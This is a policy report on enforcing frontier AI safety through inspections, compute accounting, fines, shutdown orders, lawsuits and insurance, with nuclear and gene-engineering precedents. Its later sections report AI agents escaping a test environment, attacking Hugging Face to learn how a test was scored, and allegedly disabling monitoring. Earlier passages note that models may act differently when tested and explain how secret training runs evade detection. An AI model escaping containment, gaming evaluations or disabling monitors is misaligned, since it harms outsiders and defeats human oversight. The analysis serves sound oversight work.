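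Even one refusal can distort the results of voluntary testing, because a developer can withhold the model that worries it most and offer the others. The institute's published results will then make the industry look better than it is. According to Mondaq, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to give the institute a legal basis. OpenAI has suggested a central role for it in any new British system. A legal right to test would help most if it covered models that companies use only internally or release to a few partners. The institute would still need other evidence, because models may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

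### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit, could provide some of that evidence. They might see that a training run went wrong or that someone cancelled a safety review, neither of which a tester could learn from having the finished model for a week.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are the obvious model for outside evaluators at AI companies, but they have authority and independence that the companies' promises do not yet secure. A resident inspector works for an agency that can close the plant, and the plant's managers cannot choose a friendlier inspector. An AI company's evaluator may depend on that company for access, and perhaps for pay. Even inspectors with these protections can miss serious problems if they are on site, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant, where corrosion ate into the reactor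 vessel head for years.

A government could fix much of this without waiting for a full licensing system. It could choose the evaluators, charge the companies for their work and move them to another company every two or three years. The evaluators would also need permission to tell officials about a serious danger without asking the company first. Otherwise a confidentiality agreement could put them in the same position as the scientists who kept He Jiankui's secret. A new evaluator takes months to understand a company's systems, so each team should replace its members one at a time.

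### Checking chips and power

Compute is the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, and several researchers have proposed accounting for it in a similar way. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip periodically store a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if they do. The developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. They could then repeat small parts of those runs to check that the records were genuine.

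Inspectors could detect a secret training run by checking a small sample of chips. If the run uses a share *f* of the chips in a data centre, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In a centre with 100,000 chips, a sample of eight would have a 95% chance of detecting a secret run on 32,000 of them. A run on 1,000 chips would require a sample of 299 for the same chance of detection, but at the speed of an H100 it would take about 290 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

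Electricity records are easier to get, though they reveal less. A 90-day training run on 32,000 H100s, drawing 45 megawatts, uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, which a power company would have on record. But a data centre that answers customers' questions also uses a lot of power. The timing of the power use may help tell the two apart, because customers' demand rises and falls during the day while training continues overnight. A developer could hide this difference by mixing the two kinds of work.

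Small errors in accounting for compute can hide a lot, as they can with plutonium. A centre with 100,000 H100s running all year could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If inspectors could not account for 1% of that time, the missing time would be enough to train a model above the European threshold. Hiding a run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8%. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching the largest secret runs, but not every run that current laws cover.

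Shavit's scheme also requires tamper-proof chips, and the millions already sold would be hard to modify. More importantly, it covers only data centres that inspectors know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) discusses ways to find the others, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. Some proposed treaties would depend on these methods. Chip sales would be the best place to start, because an inspector who knows how many chips a company has bought can ask where they are. The IAEA had no comparable record of Iraq's equipment, much of which Iraqi engineers made themselves.

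### Signs that a detection system is failing

Someone responsible for a detection system can check it for these signs:

- Nearly all known breaches came from the companies' own reports. Inspectors who never find anything first may be looking in the wrong places.
- Journalists or campaigners keep finding breaches before officials do. Ask how they did it, and whether an official could have searched the same documents.
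- Reports describe only injuries and large losses. An industry that is growing quickly but reports no near misses probably has too narrow a definition of an incident.
- The company decides which sites, models or dates the inspectors get.
- A breach takes less time to commit and conceal than the interval between inspections.
- The smallest dangerous amount of material or compute is less than the error in the accounts.
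- Officials send complaints to the accused company and accept its answer.
- Employees outside the safety team, contractors and foreign colleagues do not know whom to tell, or would have no protection if they did.
- Inspectors and auditors often go to work for companies they have just examined.
- A company that refuses access suffers no consequence, and the public does not learn of the refusal.
- Nobody has tried to fool the system on purpose. The researchers who ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus learned more about DNA screening from 38 orders than a supplier's assurances could have told them. A regulator could arrange a similar exercise with a volunteer company by hiding an undeclared training run and seeing how long inspectors take to find it.

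## Fines, shutdown orders and prosecutions

Detecting breaches changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer loses more by being caught than it gains from the breach. Companies that build frontier AI are rich and in a hurry, so a fine that would ruin a laboratory may not deter them. Nuclear regulators can also close a plant until its owner fixes the problem, and the closure has usually cost the owner far more than the fine.

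### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and they then impose a fine *F*. If the company cares only about money, it will obey when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning famous in 1968. If skipping a safety review brings in $500 million and the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter the company. With a $500 million fine, the company would still come out $375 million ahead on average.

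Confiscating a company's $500 million gain is not enough to deter it, because the company would be no worse off if caught and might never be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, deterrence requires a fine of more than $1.5 billion on top of the confiscation, for a total of more than $2 billion. If the company pays five years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, the $2 billion threshold rises to about $3.2 billion.

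Few companies can pay that much. A fine of $300 million would bankrupt a start-up with $300 million, so the threat of a larger fine would not deter it further. Improving detection is often more practical. If inspectors raised the chance of being caught from 25% to 80%, a fine of $625 million would be enough.

Large fines also give companies a reason to hide their breaches. In this example, a company that stays silent expects to pay a quarter of $2 billion, or $500 million, so it will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower. The NRC often reduces or waives a fine when an operator finds and corrects its own violation. An AI regulator that depends on companies to disclose incidents needs to offer a similar discount.

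### What AI laws allow

Fines under the new AI laws are much smaller than these sums. California's SB 53, which the state's attorney general enforces, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's RAISE Act sets higher limits for repeat violations. The EU AI Act ties fines for developers of general-purpose models to their worldwide turnover.

| Law | Maximum fine | What a $2 billion total would take |
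|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 2,000 violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 668 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Annual turnover of about $67 billion |

Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365) for a firm of any size. The €15 million minimum exceeds that only for firms with turnover below €500 million. The European law bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company that has since tripled its revenue would lose less than four days' revenue at its current rate.

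The maximum fine, eleven days of revenue, can be less than a company gains by skipping tests. Suppose a new model will raise a company's revenue by half, and the company releases it a month early by skipping a month of testing. The extra month of sales is worth 15 days of its old revenue. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the maximum fine would be smaller than the extra revenue, though the cost of running the model would narrow the gap.

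California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the compute used to train a model. For violations that caused serious harm, the maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on compute could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. Unlike a percentage of turnover, this method allows large fines for a start-up that spends heavily before it has any revenue.

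One defence of SB 53's low limit on fines is that the law is mainly meant to produce information. Ziosi and her co-authors describe it as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later laws. A fine for failing to report an incident only has to exceed what the company gains by staying silent, which may be much less than it gained by skipping a precaution. But that gain can also be large. After OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on another company, several states opened investigations, and avoiding those would be worth more than $1 million to almost any large developer.

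### Why an order to stop can deter when a fine does not

A company in a race breaks rules to save time, and a shutdown order delays it, so the same calculation can be done in weeks. If skipping a review saves four weeks and the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the order must last more than 16 weeks to deter it. A regulator can estimate how long a review takes much more easily than the profit from being first. A 16-week order covering everything the company sold would cost it about ten times as much revenue as the maximum European fine.

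A shutdown order limited to training would let the company keep selling its existing products, but the company would still fall behind its rivals, which it was trying to avoid. The order can also last until the fault is fixed, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. In the meantime, the order protects the public, which matters when the developer sincerely believes its work is safe and would pay a fine and carry on.

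Shutdown orders also hurt a company's customers and employees. A regulator may hesitate to close a power station in a cold winter, or to switch off an AI model that hospitals use. If the company expects that hesitation, the threat of a shutdown will deter it much less. An order to stop training causes less disruption than an order to withdraw a product, so regulators should find it easier to use.

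### Two reactors that had to stay shut

The NRC issues a written notice for minor violations. For more serious ones it adds inspections or a fine, which by law cannot exceed roughly $370,000 per violation per day. It can also ban a person from nuclear work. It can change, suspend or revoke a licence, immediately if safety requires it, and the operator can then ask for a hearing. It refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

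The NRC closed Peach Bottom in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. One of the plant's two reactors stayed shut for about two years and the other for longer. In August 1988 the agency also fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, a record at the time, and imposed small fines on 33 of the operators. The company later paid about $131 million, more than 100 times its fine, just to settle claims by the plant's co-owners over the closure.

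In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was already shut for refuelling, found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor lid. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004. In 2005 the agency fined the owner, FirstEnergy, $5.45 million, still the largest fine in its history. A reactor the size of Davis-Besse takes in about that much in five days when electricity sells at $50 a megawatt-hour. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC. Juries convicted two former employees, who received probation. Repairs and replacement electricity cost around $600 million, about 18 times the two payments combined.

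In November 2001, worried about cracks in similar reactors, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by the end of the year for an inspection. FirstEnergy asked to keep running until its planned refuelling, and the NRC allowed the plant to run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare the company money. A regulator's reluctance can therefore weaken a shutdown order even where the law is clear.

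The effect of these closures on other operators is hard to separate from the effects of new rules and peer inspections. FirstEnergy's employees knew that the NRC could close a plant for years, yet some of them misled the agency, perhaps partly to avoid a closure. An agency that relies on severe orders needs its own sources of information, because the people it regulates have more reason to hide problems.

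### Penalties in genetic engineering

Regulators of genetic engineering have mostly punished people by withdrawing money or permission. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of the first people punished this way. In July 1980 he gave genetically altered bone marrow cells to two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review committee had not approved the experiment and rejected his application that same month. The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients.

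Newspapers reported the experiment in October. Cline resigned as head of his division and lost several research grants. For three years, the NIH attached a report on his conduct to his funding applications and required special approval for further work of this kind. He kept his professorship. No law had made the experiment a crime, but losing standing and money was a serious punishment for a scientist who depended on public grants, though it would have meant much less to a private clinic.

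In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency imposed a $20,000 fine on Advanced Genetic Sciences, the California company that tested bacteria on its own roof. The agency cut the fine to $13,000 after dropping its claim that the company had deliberately falsified data. It also suspended the company's permit for an outdoor trial and made it repeat some tests. The trial took place in April 1987, about 13 months after the suspension. Local opposition caused part of the delay, but the wait was still a much heavier penalty for a young company than the fine.

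The most serious case was the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Researchers injected him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration halted all trials at the university's gene therapy institute. The government alleged that the researchers had failed to report earlier side effects properly and had misled officials. The university admitted no wrongdoing but paid about $517,000 in 2005 to settle the case. A children's hospital in Washington that had taken part in the trial paid a similar amount. James Wilson, who ran the institute, accepted limits on his work with human subjects that lasted until 2010.

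The halt came about four months after Gelsinger's death, while the settlement took more than five years. After the death, the NIH asked about other trials that used the same type of virus and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly, as the rules required. If officials have about a 6% chance of hearing of a problem on time, a penalty would have to be about 18 times the gain from hiding it to deter researchers.

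After the He Jiankui case, China amended its criminal code to forbid anyone to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The ban took effect in March 2021 and carries a sentence of up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. He Jiankui had been convicted of practising medicine without a licence, a charge that might not have worked against a qualified doctor. The new provision covers doctors too, but it does not ban editing embryos in a laboratory. No Chinese team has announced an edited baby since, but the provision's effect is hard to judge because a secret attempt would leave little evidence.

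Several of these penalties were for bad information, even where the danger was physical. Prosecutors in the Davis-Besse case had to prove that employees had lied, which was easier than proving how much metal a reactor lid can safely lose to acid. Prosecuting technology developers in the same way would require a law that obliges them to report specific facts to an official, because a company that has promised only to act responsibly has said very little that could be false.

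### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and software. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. It says they were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set them, but METR, which examined the records, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French account of the state's later lawsuit, the agents took 17,600 actions, and Hugging Face's security team worked full time for two weeks to clean up.

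OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but California alleges that the company had earlier warnings. The warnings Clubic lists are an agent seen on the internet on 26 May, an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June and a service failure on 4 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, allegedly without closer monitoring.

The best independent account cannot establish who was at fault. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied activity from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem. A court would most want to know those facts before imposing a penalty.

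At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The agency added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or huge losses, only the law's clause on deceptive models could have applied, and that clause excludes evaluations. But when a test environment leaks, an evaluation can harm outsiders in the same way as ordinary use.

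*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, though SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

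OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports expanding SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would close much of the gap in coverage, but a maximum fine of $1 million would do little to enforce this requirement.

### California's case against OpenAI

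On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first state lawsuit over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much older laws because the state's AI law did not fit.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, then tested dangerous models without them. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

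The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 such incidents were public, according to Clubic. If officials heard only of the public incidents, their chance of learning about any one incident was at most about a third. The true chance would be lower still, because OpenAI cannot report an escape it failed to notice. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a further allegation that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

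TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California accusa* reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the incidents were of low severity and none was on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Losing control of an agent can presumably mean anything from a blocked connection to a serious intrusion, so the count of 80 is hard to interpret without a description of each case. The attorney general blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. His office sent the company a subpoena at the end of September and, by Clubic's account, received a 14-page letter with no documents, then some already public material and some redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it gave his staff several technical briefings and answered their questions.

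According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California is asking the court for orders that change how OpenAI tests its models, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its operating company.

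The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each defendant, the total is $400,000. If the court instead counts each California customer who was misled, 400,000 customers would bring the total to $2 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted more than 200,000 violations. OpenAI's statements about its safeguards may therefore cost it more than the attack itself.

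The court orders could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. After another escape on 20 September, the company announced a pause in training with no end date. According to the complaint, the pause ended on 1 October, six days after the announcement. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but a judge could hold it in contempt for defying a court order.

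Public nuisance is the less predictable of the two claims. California courts have accepted it in unusual cases, including one against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because judges would then be regulating a whole industry. A judge in San Francisco would face a similar difficulty, because there is no agreed standard for how secure an AI test environment must be, and the court would have to write one or appoint an expert to do it.

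OpenAI's main public answer is that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesman also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission, and an order that slows only OpenAI would help its rivals and leave their testing unchanged. But if the claim that OpenAI ignored specific warnings is true, other companies' failures do not excuse it.

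The suit may also lead other developers to disclose less, because OpenAI published much of the evidence that the state is now using against it. A settlement could limit this effect by being more lenient about incidents that OpenAI disclosed promptly than about those it kept quiet.

California has its own financial reasons to hesitate over harsh orders. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Much less money was at stake when the NRC spared Davis-Besse a few weeks of lost income.

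No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, so other cases may move faster than this one. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded an explanation from the company, according to the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Russian trade site Sostav reports that a few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a broader suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further AI development. Courts rarely stop a whole industry, so California's narrower request seems more likely to succeed.

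Criminal charges over the attack itself look unlikely. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to do that. If anyone made false statements to officials, those would be easier to prosecute, as at Davis-Besse.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An official confirmed this on 30 September 2026. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

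The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order that forbids the conduct, then seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. This process is a slow deterrent, but the later penalties can be large. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the maximum share that the European AI law allows. Facebook's share price still rose when the news came out, which suggests that investors had expected worse.

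FTC orders can require more than payment. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum settled a complaint that it had misled customers about facial recognition, and the FTC made it delete the models it had built with their pictures. Deletion takes away what a company built through the breach, so the company has to spend time building a replacement. For a frontier developer, losing a model that took months to train would probably hurt more than any fine in the AI laws. However, a deletion order would not recover copies that had already been published or stolen.

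It is uncertain whether the FTC would go that far. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is suspicious of large AI companies, but he also helps lead the task force that works with six of them under the White House Accord. A consumer protection agency is also better equipped to judge whether a company kept its promises than whether those promises were strict enough.

### The European Commission's new powers

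Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It is the only one of these authorities with a specific legal power to order a frontier model off the market.

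As of late November 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have used its powers under the AI Act to fine a developer or have a model withdrawn. It has had those powers for less than four months, which is too short a time to draw conclusions. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after opening investigations in March 2024. The AI Act also gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

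The Commission's power to act against the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that the attack involved GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model, and it could argue that the exclusion covers at least the unreleased one. But in 2025 OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers should manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including development. The Commission uses the code to judge whether signatories comply, so it may be able to ask about the testing. Its authority would be clearer if European lawmakers narrowed the exclusion for models that can attack outside systems.

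### Bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal AI law. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for records about the attack, with little success. According to Reuters, some legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would go further, barring a model from the market unless its developer took part in federal testing and fining violators at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

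A daily fine is better than a one-time fine because it grows until the company complies. But at the minimum rate, a violation would have to continue for 2,000 days (about five and a half years) before the fines reached $2 billion, so the ban on release would be the stronger deterrent.

Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers if the President vetoes them. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. A law requiring audits or incident reports therefore has better prospects than one requiring licences. Several companies have already accepted outside auditors, and OpenAI has called for compulsory national rules.

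Congress might pass such a law only in exchange for limiting the states' own powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and many technology companies want one national standard to replace them. If Congress agreed, SB 53's fines could disappear, which would be a small loss. Losing the general laws on fraud and nuisance would matter more, because California's lawsuit depends on them. A federal law that overrides state rules should therefore explicitly keep those general laws in force for AI developers.

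## Liability and compulsory insurance

Victims have a reason to investigate and sue because they receive the damages, whereas fines go to the government. The prospect of paying damages can also lead a developer to prevent harms that no regulator thought to forbid. This threat is weakest for the largest disasters, because the developer would run out of money long before paying for them.

### How damages give guidelines some force

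American victims usually have to prove *negligence*, meaning that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Courts often judge care by what other companies do, so a victim can use a voluntary guideline as evidence against a developer that ignored it. A company can be liable even if it followed common practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied them.

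Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer because the developer holds most of the records and there is no agreed standard of care. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of doing $200 million of damage. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $10 million on average. A precaution that halves the risk saves it $5 million, so the developer gains by spending $4 million on it, even if no guideline mentions it.

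### The limit set by a firm's assets

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the public $5 billion on average and the firm only $50 million. A firm that cares only about money won't buy it.

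The firm also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can bring the damage below $10 billion, because it goes bankrupt whether the damage is $20 billion or $1 trillion. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders.

Some AI developers are much richer than this. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover, but that most start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, though his financial data date from mid-2025 and both companies have grown a great deal since. But $20 billion is only 2% of the harm in the example, and no company could pay for all of that harm.

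### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced this problem in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act requires all operators to buy insurance in advance and share the cost of a serious accident. The sums below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
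|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for a yearly premium from the site's owner | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective payments | All operators, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed sum |

The first two layers provide $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the operators would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with 20 reactors would owe almost $950 million for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a good reason to want that plant inspected.

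Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Since 1988 their claims have gone through a single federal procedure, as *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) explains. The Paris Convention, a treaty used mainly in Europe, also makes operators strictly liable. Its three layers of cover come from insurers, the country concerned and the member countries together, and total at least €1.5 billion, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

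The American system has paid out for one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. During the emergency, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers later compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

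### Whether the ceiling is a subsidy

Critics call the ceiling on liability a subsidy, because the public bears any damage above it. AIER (2026), an American free-market research institute, counts it among the special favours that nuclear power has needed from the start. The ceiling was originally much lower, at $560 million from 1959 to 1982.

The value of the subsidy depends on how likely a huge accident is. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion would be above the ceiling. At a probability of one in 100,000 a year, the subsidy is worth about $840,000 per reactor annually, or roughly 10 cents per megawatt-hour. At one in 10,000, it is ten times as much. Published estimates differ even more widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year, while in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at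 about $600,000.

Supporters reply that without the ceiling there would be no industry and no guaranteed compensation. The second claim is more convincing. Japan gave its operators unlimited liability and still built more than 50 reactors. But unlimited liability did not guarantee compensation after Fukushima, when the plant's owner could not pay the victims by itself and the government had to provide the money. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly four times the American ceiling, so the American system would not guarantee payment after an accident of that size either.

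A greater weakness of the Price-Anderson Act is that the operator at fault pays so little. It owes the same retrospective payment per reactor as every other operator, even if it could afford far more. Much of its financial incentive to be careful comes from the risk of losing its own plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid the public.

### How nuclear insurers price safety

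American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the first $500 million of liability cover. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the safety index of INPO, the operators' own inspection body, even though INPO usually keeps that index private.

Operators insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. Its members pay for one another's accidents, so they want it to charge careless members more. NEIL has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums, so a bad rating can raise what an operator pays.

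The expense is small, though. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for liability cover, roughly what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day when electricity sells at $50 a megawatt-hour. Taylor and Wolak (2012) note in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that Texas electricity prices reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, the same reactor would earn $3 million in an hour, and a higher premium would hardly affect its owner's decision about whether to shut it down for a repair.

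An insurer's power to refuse cover matters more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the plant, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An operator that left INPO would risk losing the insurance it needs to run a reactor.

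Insurers may also be more cautious than officials in estimating risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual incidents as evidence that the insurers were closer. Over its whole history, however, the industry has had three well-known accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 6,700, which is nearer to the government's figure. Premiums also cover the insurers' costs and a margin for uncertainty, so an estimate based on them overstates the risk the insurers expected.

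### StarLink maize

Aventis CropScience modified StarLink maize to produce a protein that kills insects. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, because the protein might cause allergies. In September 2000 campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Farmers had planted it on less than 1% of American maize land, but it had mixed with other maize through pollen and shared grain stores. Food companies recalled about 300 products.

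Federal health officials tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was responsible. The damage was mainly financial. Aventis and several food companies settled a consumer lawsuit for $9 million in 2002. The next year, Aventis and a seed company agreed to pay about $110 million to farmers who had not planted StarLink but said it had cost them sales. Aventis also spent heavily to buy back the maize.

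It is unclear how much of the farmers' loss this covered. One team of economists estimated the loss at between $26 million and $288 million. Colin Carter and Aaron Smith instead estimated that StarLink had lowered maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year, which would mean a loss of more than $1.2 billion on an $18 billion crop.

Suing Aventis was practical because a cheap test could identify StarLink, one company held the permit, and that company could pay. Victims of a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory might have none of these advantages.

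The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, an international agreement in force since 2018, covers damage from modified organisms that cross borders. Member countries must require whoever controls a harmful organism to contain it and repair damage to biological diversity. If the operator fails to act, officials can do the work and charge the operator. Each country decides whether liability is strict, whether to cap it and whether to require insurance. About 50 countries have joined, but the United States has not. The protocol offers little to farmers who lose sales, as most of the StarLink claimants said they had.

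### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge AI developers for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for. Courts would impose punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after a smaller accident that signals a risk of catastrophe. Weil would combine this with strict liability.

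Suppose a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. The release also has a 1% chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay, on average, 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, in punitive damages. The developer would then bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe even if the catastrophe never happened.

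The amount depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall to $1 billion. US constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 200 times the loss.

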